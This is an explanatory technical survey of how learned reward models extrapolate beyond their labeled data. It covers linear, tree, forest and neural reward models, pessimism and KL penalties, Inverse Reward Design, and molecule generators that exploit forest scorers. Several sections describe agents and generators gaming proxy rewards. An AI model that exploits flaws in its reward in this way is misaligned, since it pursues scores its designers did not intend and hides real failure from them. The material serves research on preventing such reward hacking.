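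Zhu and colleagues conclude that the greedy policy loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1. One step of their proof assumes n above 500, but the loss comes from the single label, so it does not depend on the number of comparisons of a₁ with a₂. The greedy policy fails because it ignores how well the data support each estimate, so it can choose an action whose high score depends on a weight estimated from very few labels.

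### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

Their remedy is to consider every weight vector within the error bound of ŵ and judge each policy by the worst of them. Write φ for the average features of the states a policy chooses, and f for the error bound. The pessimistic value is then

ŵ · (φ − v) − f √((φ − v)ᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹(φ − v))

and the method chooses the policy with the highest value. The vector v is a reference point. It is necessary because labels carry information only about differences. Suppose every glass of lemonade contains the same amount of water, and water is one of the features. With v = 0 the formula would count the untested weight on water against all glasses and could make every penalty enormous. Measuring from a typical glass removes this, and Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data.

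In the four-action example, the first weight's entry in Σ_D is only 1/n, so the penalty on a₁ and a₂ is roughly f√n. As f shrinks like 1/√n, this penalty never goes away. The penalty on a₄ does, because nearly all the labels test its one feature. With probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of the pessimistic policy is at most a constant times

√((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

so four times as many labels halve it. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can beat the pessimistic one by more than a constant factor on the hardest problems with the same coverage.

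This guarantee relies on the coverage assumption that the factor √(uᵀΣ_D⁻¹u) stays bounded when u is the best policy's average features minus v. The data need not cover other policies at all. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) draws the same contrast for rewards in general. A pessimistic choice needs good data on just one good policy, while a greedy choice needs enough data on every option, because a rarely sampled option can look best by luck.

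According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even a linear model with five features needs an enormous dataset if the data barely overlap with what the best policy does. The survey concludes that coverage usually limits learning from fixed data more than model complexity does.

Pessimism solves half of the lemonade problem. If salt is one of the features, its penalty for a salted glass is huge, so the machine leaves the salt out. But it still pours ten spoons of sugar, because after 600 tastings the slope is known to within about 0.15, and every slope in that range gives the sweetest glass the highest score. If the engineer adds h, the number of spoons beyond three, the same method stops at three spoons, which is best under truth A and loses 7 under truth B. Pessimism therefore protects only against errors that the features can represent, and someone has to think of those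 errors in advance.

### Coverage with a KL penalty

The greedy policy in Zhu and colleagues' example can move any distance from a reference policy. In practice, a KL penalty limits that distance, which changes how much coverage the policy needs.

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare reinforcement learning with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses no separate reward model. They prove that DPO needs global coverage, meaning that no policy gives any response more than a fixed multiple of its probability under the reference policy. Otherwise DPO can shift probability to responses that the reference policy never gives, which makes the KL divergence infinite. Reinforcement learning applies the KL penalty to responses sampled from the policy itself. If the learned rewards are bounded, it is enough to cover policies within a certain KL divergence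 of the reference policy. The multiple for these policies can still be exponentially large, so the guarantee can be weak.

They conjectured that covering only the best policy would not be enough, because a KL penalty induces too little caution. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) proved a more favorable result for true rewards between 0 and 1. If the data cover the best policy, optimizing the estimated reward with a KL penalty works without a pessimistic correction. In the earlier notation for the KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor between e^(−1/τ) and e^(1/τ).

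This result conflicts less with the four-action example than it seems to. The best policy under a KL penalty gives some probability to everything the reference policy does, so covering that best policy is a broad requirement. If the reference policy regularly chose a₁ or a₂, meeting this requirement would take far more than one label on the first weight. The protection also fades as the penalty weakens, because the limit e^(1/τ) grows very fast. The same factor appears in Wu and colleagues' bound for learning from new labels as they arrive.

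### When extrapolation finds the best answer

A linear model can also find a good response that no one labeled. Song and colleagues set up 100 responses, each with 16 features. For 99 of them, they drew the features at random and scaled each response's features so that their absolute values added up to 1. They gave the last response a 1 for the first feature and 0 for the rest. The true reward was linear, with a weight of 5 on the first feature and random weights between −2 and 2 on the others, so the last response earned 5, the highest reward possible.

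The experiment used 10,000 comparisons generated from the Bradley-Terry model, all among the first 50 responses, so the best response never appeared in a label. One policy was then trained by reinforcement learning on a fitted reward model, and another by DPO. In both cases the probability of the best response rose during training, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data fell, which someone tracking only the labeled responses might have mistaken for a training failure.

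The extrapolation succeeded because the conditions were ideal. The first 50 responses varied in all 16 directions, there were 625 labels per weight, and the true reward was linear in exactly the features the model used. This is the same situation as the lemonade machine under truth B. The experiment shows that a linear model can recover a linear reward from half the responses, but it is not evidence that human preferences are linear in a network's features.

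Song and colleagues also removed the shared features, so a label on one response carried no information about another. They used 500 responses with random rewards and labeled only pairs from the first half. DPO then raised the average probability of the unlabeled responses, although it had no information about which were good.

### Inverse Reward Design

Pessimism about salt has an older counterpart in robotics, where the designer writes the reward by hand. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats this reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as its definition. The method learns from this proxy reward and the environment it was meant for instead of from preference labels. The same kind of gap still appears, because a designer who never thinks of lava has no reason to penalize it.

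Their method assumes that designers tend to choose proxies that work well where they test them:

P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β × average true reward, under w, of the behavior the proxy produces in the training world)

where β reflects how good the designer is at this. Bayes' rule turns it into a posterior distribution over the true weights w. Weights that would reward the same training behavior equally well, relative to the alternatives, remain as likely as each other as they were in the prior.

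The test world, Lavaland, is a grid on which a robot has to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The training map is 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map is 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. Since the training map contains no lava, every weight on lava produces the same behavior there, so the posterior for that weight is as wide as the prior. A robot that follows the proxy literally may drive straight through the lava.

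The posterior alone does not prevent this. Maximizing the average reward over the posterior is the same as using the average weights, so if the prior for lava is centered on zero, the robot treats lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample weight vectors and choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the samples. Like Zhu and colleagues, they need a reference point, and the average features from the training world worked best. Taking the worst case separately at each step also worked better than taking it over the whole path, because a single sample then has to give a low reward to only one terrain. The robot that planned this way entered lava in a smaller share of runs than the literal robot did.

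They also tested a case analogous to features that vary together, in which two sensors gave the same terrain readings throughout training. In the test, one sensor identified lava as the target and the other identified it as grass. The risk-averse robot went to the target that both sensors identified as the target.

### Lava without a feature of its own

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that these tests are unrealistic because they give the robot a ready-made indicator for lava. In a harder version, each terrain instead produced a random pattern of 50 numbers, and the designer forgot that lava existed. One proxy came from a linear regression on the raw numbers for dirt, grass and target. The posterior then included weights that would penalize lava's unfamiliar pattern, and the robot avoided lava about as well as before.

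The other proxy first classified each cell as dirt, grass or target and then assigned a reward to the class. This was much harder for every method. The classifier had no category for lava, so it was fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as the target. Uncertainty about the weights helps only if the robot receives different features for lava than for the familiar terrains. If lava and dirt have identical features, every linear reward gives them the same score.

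A cautious robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) describes a related problem, "blindness to success", in which a planner gives so much weight to certainty that it stays in safe states and ignores its goal. In the paper's gridworld, features that were zero in early environments appeared in later ones, and the robot learned their weights from answers to further questions. A program that knew the true reward answered these questions, so the test was easier than one with people would be.

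To make the robot cautious in their muddy village, Ellis and colleagues computed a posterior over 64 weight vectors and planned to give a terrain the lowest possible weight if the uncertainty about its weight passed a threshold. With a uniform prior, the share of time in mud fell from 31%, 17% and 90% on the three test routes to 21%, 0% and 0%. On the second route, the robot's path grew from 267 to 436 units. But the uncertainty about mud never reached the threshold, so mud's weight was the posterior average. The allowed weights ran from −2 to 1 and averaged −0.5 before any data. The robot may therefore have avoided mud more because of this range than because of the rule for handling uncertainty.

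All these methods also fail if no set of weights approximates the true reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of describing each terrain in Lavaland by the red, green and blue values of its color. People's preferences among grass, dirt and lava are unlikely to follow a weighted sum of those values. A model that can split the colors into regions and score each one separately would not have this problem.

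## Trees and forests

A decision tree sorts states with a series of threshold tests, such as whether the red value of a terrain's color is above 0.6. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf, and all states that reach the same leaf get the same score. In Lavaland, one leaf could hold the greens of grass and another the browns of dirt, and each leaf could have any reward. Lava's color would also fall into one of these leaves, so a robot trained without lava would treat it as grass or dirt.

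Each test compares one feature with one threshold, so each leaf corresponds to a box in feature space with sides parallel to the axes:

r(s) = c_ℓ for every state s in box ℓ

A tree divides the whole state space into boxes. The fitting algorithm places boundaries only between examples in the data, so the outer boxes extend without limit beyond the outermost examples. An unlabeled state in an outer box gets the same reward as the labeled states in that box, which are usually the ones nearest to it. *Stochastic Threshold Model Trees* (2020) describes the same behavior in forests, which average many trees.

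For the lemonade, the natural thresholds are halfway between the tasted amounts, at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 spoons. Fitting one reward per box gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, with the same loss of 0.445 per label as the linear model. Every drink above 2.5 spoons scores 3, so they all tie for the highest score. If the optimizer picks an amount between 2.5 and 10 uniformly at random, the true reward averages −0.28 under truth A and 6.25 under truth B. With the linear model, the optimizer picks ten spoons, and the true reward is −4 under truth A and 10 under truth B.

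Few optimizers pick uniformly, and the outcome depends on how they break ties. Best-of-N chooses among glasses the machine would have poured anyway, and most of those above 2.5 spoons are only slightly above it:

| Glasses drawn (N) | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth A, linear model | 1.47 | 2.31 | 2.53 | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| Truth A, tree | 1.47 | 2.25 | 2.61 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
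| Truth B, linear model | 1.53 | 2.53 | 3.27 | 3.84 | 4.74 |
| Truth B, tree | 1.53 | 2.43 | 2.96 | 3.03 | 3.03 |

With the tree, more search does no harm under truth A, because a glass with eight spoons scores the same as one with three. The KL divergence from the original pours also stops growing, at 1.84 nats. A KL penalty likewise preserves the relative probabilities of tied glasses, since the optimal policy multiplies the probability of every glass above 2.5 spoons by the same factor.

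A plateau gives the machine no incentive to add more sugar, but no incentive to return to less either. If the machine starts at nine spoons, pouring a little less leaves the score unchanged, and pouring much less lowers it. Any other consideration can then determine how much it pours. If the objective also included a hundredth of a point per spoon for using up old sugar, the machine would pour ten. The tree also gives five spoons of salt the same score as none, because no threshold on salt separates the labeled glasses.

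### Growing a reward tree from comparisons

Fitting a tree is harder when people compare whole trajectories. Each label then covers many states, and gradient descent can't adjust the tree's thresholds, because a small change to one usually doesn't change any prediction. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) introduced a method that replaces the full problem with a series of simpler ones. Bewley and colleagues refined the method into four stages.

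The first stage, return estimation, doesn't use features. It treats each trajectory as a player in a tournament and uses the Bradley-Terry model to estimate its total reward, gᵢ. It then shifts and rescales the estimates without changing their order.

The second stage divides each total among the boxes. If trajectory i has Tᵢ steps, each step gets an equal share of the credit, gᵢ/Tᵢ. The reward of a leaf is the average credit of the steps inside it:

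r_ℓ = Σᵢ (nᵢ_ℓ / n_ℓ) × (gᵢ / Tᵢ)

where nᵢ_ℓ is the number of steps that trajectory i spends in leaf ℓ, and n_ℓ is the total for all trajectories. This is crude, because a good trajectory can contain bad moments, but Bewley and Lecue found it more robust than several more sophisticated rules.

In the third stage, growth, the algorithm starts with a single box and repeatedly adds the split that most reduces the number of labels the tree gets wrong, considering every leaf, every feature and every midpoint between neighboring values in the data. With the lemonade labels, the first split is at 1.5 spoons because it separates the glasses in four of the six pairs, while either of the other thresholds would separate only three. Splits at 0.5 and 2.5 follow, and growth ends there because no tasted glass held more than three spoons.

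The last stage prunes the tree by removing splits one at a time until a single leaf remains. It then keeps the version with the lowest error after adding a small penalty for each leaf.

### Trees against neural networks in the air

Bewley and colleagues tested the method on three simulated flying tasks, each with 30 features. In Follow, an aircraft has to join another jet in formation. In Chase, it has to stay 20 units from a jet that turns at random, without dropping below an altitude of 50. In Land, it has to approach a runway. A program that knew the true reward supplied 1,000 preferences over 200 trajectories. They repeated each experiment ten times.

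The results are regret ratios. A ratio of 0 means that an agent with the learned reward did as well as one with the true reward, and 1 means that it did no better than random. Negative ratios mean that the learned reward worked better than the true one, perhaps because it was easier to plan with. The table gives the median, with the best repeat in brackets:

| Task | Neural network | Tree split by label errors | Tree split by variance |
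|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 (−0.010) | 0.120 (0.057) | 0.284 (0.158) |
| Chase | −0.030 (−0.051) | 0.040 (−0.011) | 0.126 (0.065) |
| Land | 0.014 (−0.030) | 0.050 (0.011) | 0.062 (0.010) |

The last column uses Bewley and Lecue's original rule, which chooses splits that make the credits within each leaf as similar as possible. Counting label errors directly gave a better median on every task, but the neural network still came first.

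The gap was widest on Follow, where the true reward is linear. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees catch up as the true reward becomes less linear, though they say this needs further tests. The suggestion is plausible because a tree can only approximate a slope with flat steps, and an agent moving within one step gets no signal about which direction increases the reward. On Follow and Land, the trees built by counting label errors predicted the labels better than the networks did but still produced worse policies.

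Trees performed well even with poor data. Neither model class did much worse with only a quarter of the preferences or trajectories, or with up to about 20% of labels wrong. But the tests put little optimization pressure on the rewards. The planner tried only about 200 action sequences before each move, and the agent's latest flights kept being labeled, so the range of states the data covered shifted with the policy.

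The best Chase tree had 17 leaves, few enough for a person to read. It included the altitude limit, which the agent broke in only eight of 500 flights. But its lowest distance threshold was 43.3, although the ideal distance was 20. If the other features stay the same, closing in from 43 units to 20 raises the true reward by 23 but doesn't change the tree's score. Flying on from 20 units to 0 doesn't change the tree's score either.

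### A leaf with one time step

Leaf 13 of the same tree shows another weakness. It contained only one of the roughly 4,000 time steps in the data. That step came from the eighth-best of the 200 trajectories, but the aircraft was then more than 73 units from the jet it was chasing. With only one step in the leaf, the average in the formula reduces to gᵢ/Tᵢ, so this poor position received the full average credit of an excellent flight.

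Thin leaves are prone to exploitation because an average over one step is much noisier than an average over hundreds, and optimization favors the highest score. The wrong reward also applies to the whole box, including states that no trajectory visited. It did no visible harm here, as the agent that used this tree had a regret ratio of −0.011, but a stronger optimizer might have found a way to stay in the leaf. Bewley and colleagues could, however, find the leaf, trace its reward to one flight and see what was wrong, which would be much harder with a neural network.

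An uncertainty estimate may not reveal the error. In Bewley and Lecue's version, each leaf has a variance, which is the average squared difference between the leaf's reward and the credits inside it. For a leaf with one step, this is zero, so the least reliable leaf looks the most certain. *Hyperboost* (2021) describes how SMAC, a program that uses forests to tune the settings of other algorithms, raises any leaf variance below 0.01 to 0.01. This keeps leaves with little data from looking completely certain, but a state just inside the box and one a thousand units away still get the same variance.

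### What a forest adds

A random forest fits many trees to random resamples of the data, usually with a random choice of features at each split, and averages their scores. An unusual leaf value in one tree therefore has little effect on the forest's score. Because that score is an average, it stays within the range of the trees' leaf values.

Forests can't predict a value higher than any in their training data, which is often a drawback in ordinary prediction. *Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) reports that forests, which therefore can't forecast a record harvest, failed to outperform linear regression at predicting Iowa's corn yields. In a reward model, the same limit prevents the runaway scores of a linear model, but it also means that a state better than all the labeled ones can't score higher than the best of them.

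Disagreement among a forest's trees does not reliably show which scores for unfamiliar states to distrust. Suppose an engineer fits many trees to resamples of 600 lemonade tastings. Relative to zero spoons, the score for three spoons has a standard deviation of about 0.23 across the trees. The score for ten spoons has exactly the same standard deviation, because every tree puts both glasses in the same box. For linear models fitted to the same resamples, the standard deviation rises from 0.22 at three spoons to 0.74 at ten. Under truth A, the forest overrates ten spoons by 7, about 30 times the standard deviation across its trees.

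Varying the thresholds from tree to tree improves a forest's uncertainty estimates only between the labeled states. *Asynchronous Decentralized Bayesian Optimization for Large Scale Hyperparameter Optimization* (2022) tested this for Bayesian optimization, which fits a fast model to the results of a few slow experiments and uses its predictions and uncertainty to choose the next one. Random thresholds made a forest's uncertainty comparable to a Gaussian process's within the range of the data, but outside that range the uncertainty remained constant. Past the last split in every tree, no tree's score changes, so the disagreement among the trees can't change either.

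Better uncertainty estimates require something other than the trees' disagreement. Lakshminarayanan, Roy and Teh (2015), in *Mondrian Forests for Large-Scale Regression when Uncertainty Matters*, added a hierarchical Gaussian prior to Mondrian forests and obtained better-calibrated uncertainty than other forests gave. *ENTMOOT* (2020) estimates uncertainty from the distance to the nearest data point, which keeps growing as inputs move away from the data.

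Subtracting a multiple of that distance from the score would also give the lemonade machine the missing incentive to return. Any positive penalty makes three spoons the best choice with the tree, but the linear model needs a penalty above 1 per spoon to outweigh its slope. Either way, the machine would lose 7 under truth B.

### Boosted trees

Boosting adds trees together instead of averaging them. Each new tree corrects the errors of the sum so far. The sum is still constant within boxes and flat beyond the last threshold, but it can be higher than any leaf value in any one tree.

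Suppose tasters find that three spoons of sugar raise a plain glass's score by 3 and that ice raises it by 2, but nobody tastes a glass with both. Boosted trees with one split each would learn the two effects separately and predict that sugar and ice together add 5. A single tree that split on sugar first would predict 3. The boosted model is right if the effects add up, but an optimizer using it will choose the untasted combination whether or not they do.

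### Molecules that fool forests

Drug designers have put forests to a harder test by optimizing against their predictions. A generator proposes molecules, a forest predicts whether each would act on a chosen protein, and the generator learns to raise that prediction. The forest is trained on laboratory records of which molecules were active, so these experiments are evidence about how forests behave under optimization, but not about preference labels.

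In *On Failure Modes of Molecule Generators and Optimizers*, Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019) reported that generators can do well on standard measures and still fail in unintended ways. For each of three datasets, they split the data in half and trained three forests, two on the same half with different random seeds and one on the other half. A forest's score was the share of its trees that classified a molecule as active. Three kinds of generator optimized one forest's score, and the other two forests served as controls. The optimized score climbed, but the control scores lagged far behind and sometimes fell. Renz and colleagues concluded that the generators were exploiting quirks of the forest they optimized, some of which didn't carry over even to a forest trained on the same data.

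In *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022) reproduced the result but disputed the explanation. They checked the forests on molecules that no generator had produced and found that the scores already differed. For one protein, EGFR, the held-out molecules with the highest scores got 0.5 to 0.6 from the forest that the generators optimized and less than 0.2 from the control trained on the other half of the data. Any search for high scores would therefore find molecules that the controls score lower, even if it stayed among ordinary molecules. This initial difference could account for how low the control scores were during generation.

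They then built forests whose predictions agreed better. For one dataset, they doubled the number of trees to 200 and raised the minimum number of molecules per leaf from one to three. For another, they divided similar molecules evenly between the halves. In both cases they also started the generators from held-out molecules, and the gap largely disappeared. The first test changed the leaf size, the number of trees and the starting molecules together, so it doesn't show how much the small leaves had contributed to the gap.

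This is good evidence that the forests were at fault as much as the generators, which is roughly what the optimizer's curse would predict. It is weaker evidence that the optimized molecules were useful. Forests trained on similar data can make the same mistakes, and they all extend their outer boxes beyond the data in the same way, so they can agree and still be wrong. Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that generators may still exploit biases. Even when the forests agreed, one generator produced repeated rings and long chains with sulfur-sulfur bonds, which chemists would not want in a drug.

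Boosted trees have a similar record. *A data-driven generative strategy to avoid reward hacking in multi-objective molecular design* (Yoshizawa, Ishida and colleagues, 2025) used them to predict three properties of possible cancer drugs. Without a safeguard, the generator found molecules with high predicted scores that looked nothing like known drugs for the target. These molecules are only indirect evidence of exploitation, because their properties were predicted, not measured. The safeguard gives zero reward to any molecule whose similarity to the training data falls below a threshold, which is set separately for each property. With it, the generator rediscovered gefitinib, an approved drug that the researchers had removed from the training data.

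A simpler safeguard is to set the outer limits by hand. *Diverse Hits in De Novo Molecule Design*, a 2024 benchmark that scores molecules with random forests, also limits their weight, how readily they dissolve in fat, and their share of unusual fragments. *Evaluating AI-Generated Molecules for Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, still lists exploitation of the scoring model as a major risk and recommends checking molecules with methods not used in the reward.

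### Soft trees and what they reveal

Trees work best when each feature is meaningful by itself, like altitude, but a single pixel or a single number inside a language model rarely is. A neural network can first turn such inputs into meaningful features. Li (2025) trained a network to rate responses for five qualities, including helpfulness and correctness, and fitted a tree with three levels of tests to the differences between two responses' ratings. In January 2025 this model ranked first on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models.

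Li's tree gives the probability that one response beats another, not a score for each response, and threshold rules of this kind can produce cycles. Suppose the more helpful response wins if its helpfulness rating is more than 0.03 higher, and otherwise the more correct one wins. If A, B and C have helpfulness ratings of 0, 0.02 and 0.04, and A is the most correct and C the least, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, so best-of-N has no best response to pick.

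Soft trees, also called differentiable decision trees, can work on pixels directly. Each test sends a state partly left and partly right, with the share that goes left given by

p(x) = σ(β(w · x + b))

where w and b are learned and β sets how sharp the division is. The reward is the average of the leaf values, weighted by the share of the state that reaches each leaf. Small changes to w now change the reward smoothly, so gradient descent can train the whole tree on the Bradley-Terry loss. In Kalra and Brown (2023), *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, the engineer also sets a lowest and highest reward, which no state's score can exceed.

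A soft tree's score usually levels off far from the data too, but it may keep rising well beyond the data first. A tree with one soft test and two leaves 12 points apart can fit the lemonade labels almost perfectly with the function 12σ((x − 1.5)/3). It scores three spoons 2.9 above none and ten spoons 6.8 above none, so the machine pours ten. If the same tree uses only the most probable leaf, it becomes two boxes, and everything above 1.5 spoons gets the same score.

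Kalra and Brown mainly wanted to spot a bad reward before training an agent on it. In CartPole, a cart has to balance a pole without leaving a stretch of track. They generated training data with random actions, and the pole usually fell long before the cart reached the end of the track. The learned tree had a clear boundary for the pole's angle but none for the cart's position. From the usual starting point, the agent still scored 191 out of 200 with soft rewards and the full 200 with the most probable leaf. When it started at the edge of the track, it scored about 8, while an agent with the true reward scored 172. A neural network reward also failed there, with a score of 21, but its flaw became visible only after training an agent.

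In the Atari game Breakout, the tree rewarded screens with many missing bricks rather than the act of hitting a brick. This is causal confusion, in which a model rewards something that merely accompanies success. In Beam Rider, the tree mistakenly gave a low reward to the yellow flash that appears when an enemy ship explodes, probably because the same flash appears when the player loses a life. Agents trained on this reward moved to one side of the screen, stayed alive and never fired, as did agents trained on a neural network's reward.

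Using only the most probable leaf to score a state makes the tree easier to read but reduces performance. In a grid of handwritten digits, where each digit's value was the reward, soft trees earned 97% to 98% of the best possible return, compared with 93% to 95% when only the most probable leaf was used. On both Atari games, even the best tree scored well below the neural network on a mean that excludes extreme runs. Kalra and Brown suspect that rewards from a single leaf are too sparse to learn from, since an agent moving among states that fall in the same leaf gets no sign of progress. Deeper trees divide the states more finely, but Kalra and Brown found them harder to interpret.

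## Neural networks on numerical features

Like a tree, a neural network can divide the state space into regions, but within each region it scores states with a sloping linear function instead of a single value. An agent moving within one region therefore still gets a signal about which direction raises the reward. The network takes a list of numbers φ(s), such as an aircraft's altitude and its distance from another jet. With one hidden layer, the score is

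r(s) = c + Σ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ · φ(s) + bⱼ)

Each term in the sum is a unit, and the function max(0, z) is its activation, called the rectified linear unit or ReLU. A unit is off when z is negative and on when z is positive, and it switches along a flat boundary in feature space. These boundaries divide the space into regions. No unit switches inside a region, so the score is linear there. Extra layers can create many more regions, but the score is still linear within each one.

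A ReLU network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and applies one linear function in each. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses this to prove that every ray from the origin eventually enters a region it never leaves, since a ray can't re-enter a convex region after leaving it. From there on, the network's output is linear along the ray. A classifier therefore makes near-certain predictions far from the data in almost every direction, and a reward model's scores rise or fall without limit unless the slope along the ray is zero.

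### A bend that no label tests

A small lemonade network can have one bend, at three spoons:

r(x) = x + a × max(0, x − 3)

The ReLU unit counts the spoons beyond three, as the extra feature h does in the linear model, and a is the unit's weight. Truth A corresponds to a = −2 and truth B to a = 0.

| Value of a | Score at 3 spoons | 5 spoons | 7 spoons | 10 spoons | Highest-scoring pour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
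| −2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | any from 3 to 10 |
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 13.5 | 10 |

Every row has the same loss and, as with h, the weight a gets no gradient from the labels, so it stays at its initial value.

Initial weights usually come from a distribution centered on zero, so a is normally close to zero. The machine pours ten spoons whenever a is above −1, as it does with a linear model. If the initial values of a have a standard deviation of 0.5, about 2% of networks will start with a below −1 and stop at three spoons. Under truth A, these networks make the good choice, but only by luck.

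Larger networks can also bend where a unit switches off beyond the labeled range. For example, the function 5 − max(0, 5 − x) equals x up to five spoons and stays at 5 after that. The labels train its one unit because it is on in every tasted glass, but none of those glasses reaches five spoons, where the unit switches off. A ReLU network must eventually become linear, but its structure alone doesn't determine how soon or with what slope.

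### How soon the line begins

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied what gradient descent does beyond the data. Their Theorem 1 assumes a ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained with squared loss in the neural tangent kernel regime. In this regime the network is infinitely wide, its random initial weights have a particular scale, and gradient descent takes infinitesimally small steps. Training is then equivalent to regression with a fixed kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. For any direction v from the origin and any further distance h,

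(f((t + h)v) − f(tv)) / h → βᵥ as t → ∞

The limit βᵥ is a constant slope that depends on the training data and the direction. The slope's difference from βᵥ shrinks at the rate O(1/t), so the bound on it is a tenth as large at ten times the distance. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, extended linear extrapolation to infinitely wide networks with more layers and proved that networks that multiply units together can extrapolate along curves.

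Xu and colleagues then tested ordinary networks, with two or four layers and 64 to 512 units per layer, in more than 2,000 combinations of dataset and training settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions and fitted a straight line to the predictions along each one, from the edge of the training data to a further ten times the data's radius. R², the share of the variation that the line explains, was always above 0.99 according to the main text, but above 0.99 in more than 96% of cases according to the appendix.

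Even the lower figure is strong evidence that the predictions are nearly linear over long distances, but it is weaker evidence about states just outside the data, which an optimizer reaches first. If the slope doubled at one radius beyond the edge, R² over the whole distance would still be above 0.999.

A network that becomes linear can't fit a target that keeps curving. Xu and colleagues trained networks on 20,000 examples of quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots, with inputs no larger than 1, and tested them on inputs as large as 10. The networks failed to extrapolate any of the three. With suitable settings, they extrapolated the sum of the inputs' absolute values, which is linear along every direction from the origin.

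### When the line is correct

Theorem 2 of the same paper gives conditions for extrapolating correctly. The target must be linear, g(x) = β · x, and the training data must come from a distribution whose support includes a connected set with a point in every direction from the origin. Under Theorem 1's assumptions about the network and its training, the network then converges to the target everywhere as the number of examples grows. With d features, 2d hand-picked examples are enough if they consist of one point along each of d perpendicular axes and its mirror image across the origin.

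In experiments with ordinary networks, the error was small when the data covered all directions. It was much larger when some features took only positive or only negative values, or when one feature never varied. A linear model only needs the features to vary independently, but a network also needs data on both sides of zero because its slope can be different on each side.

Sugar is never negative, so the lemonade data cover only one of the two directions from zero. An engineer could fix this by subtracting 1.5 spoons from each sugar measurement, so that the tasted glasses run from −1.5 to 1.5. If the network learned directly from the rewards of these glasses, the result for hand-picked examples would apply, and an infinitely wide network would give exactly the line of truth B, even if truth A were correct.

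*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) separates two requirements that help to explain this. The network must be able to represent the target, and the data must show every place where the target bends. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but training on three will not teach it the other forty-seven. Truth A meets the first requirement, with a = −2, but fails the second because nobody tasted a glass past the bend.

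### Other activations

Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda (2020) proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* that, along each direction from the origin, a finite network of any depth and width approaches a linear function if its activations are ReLU and a constant if they are tanh, which rises in an S-shape from −1 to 1. These theorems hold however the network was trained, but they describe only the limit far from the origin. For networks with one input, *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) proves that tanh and sigmoid networks approach their constants exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on the weights.

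A network's predictions can level off and still lead the optimizer far from the data. A network with one tanh unit, 6 + 6 tanh((x − 1.5)/6), is the same function as 12σ((x − 1.5)/3), the soft tree that led the machine to pour ten spoons, so it would lead the machine to do the same. The predictions can also level off far from any value in the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, where the highest value is 9, and its predictions leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

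They also tested GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language models:

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A single unit grows without limit on one side and approaches zero on the other, which might suggest that a GELU network would diverge on only one side. But 14 of the 15 networks they trained on x², with 4 to 128 units, diverged on both. Fitting a curve that rises on both sides usually takes units with positive input weights and units with negative ones, and each group dominates on its own side. The exception ended training with only positive weights. Past the third spoon, a GELU reward model should therefore usually end in a straight line too.

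A network can fail to extrapolate even when its activation matches the target. Ziyin and colleagues proposed the "snake" activation, x + sin²(x), for learning periodic functions, and in their tests it continued a sine wave beyond the training data. But Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, found that snake and other periodic activations consistently failed to extrapolate periodic functions, even when training could adjust the frequency. Snake networks often raised the frequency and used the units as nearly linear ones, which fitted the training data without finding the true period.

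Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's outputs to a standard average and spread, changes extrapolation more reliably. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single normalization layer bounds an infinitely wide network's predictions, averaged over random initializations, however far the input is from the data. Without it, the average prediction grows without limit for some datasets. They also trained ordinary networks with two layers of 128 units on three simple functions, using five seeds. Networks without normalization typically continued the trend at the edge of the data, while normalized ones soon leveled off. For the lemonade, continuing the trend means a value of a near 0.

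### What chooses among equally good fits

In the infinitely wide case, there is a formula for the effect of initialization:

trained score at x = initial score at x + correction at x

The trained function is the random initial function plus a correction, which is a weighted sum of the initial function's errors on the training examples. Beyond the training data, there are no labels to show whether the correction cancels the initial function.

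Jin and Montúfar (2020), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Mean Squared Error Regression*, describe the same preference in terms of curvature. For one input and one wide hidden layer, gradient descent approximately finds the function g that fits the data and minimizes

∫ (1/ζ(x)) × (g″(x) − f₀″(x))² dx

Here f₀ is the initial function, the double primes denote second derivatives, and ζ depends on the distribution of the initial weights. Gradient descent changes the curvature of the initial function as little as possible, and avoids such changes most strongly where ζ is small. This theorem covers only the interval between the outermost data points, so it doesn't determine the score for a fourth spoon. A version for several features covers bounded regions outside the data, but it also measures the change from the initial function.

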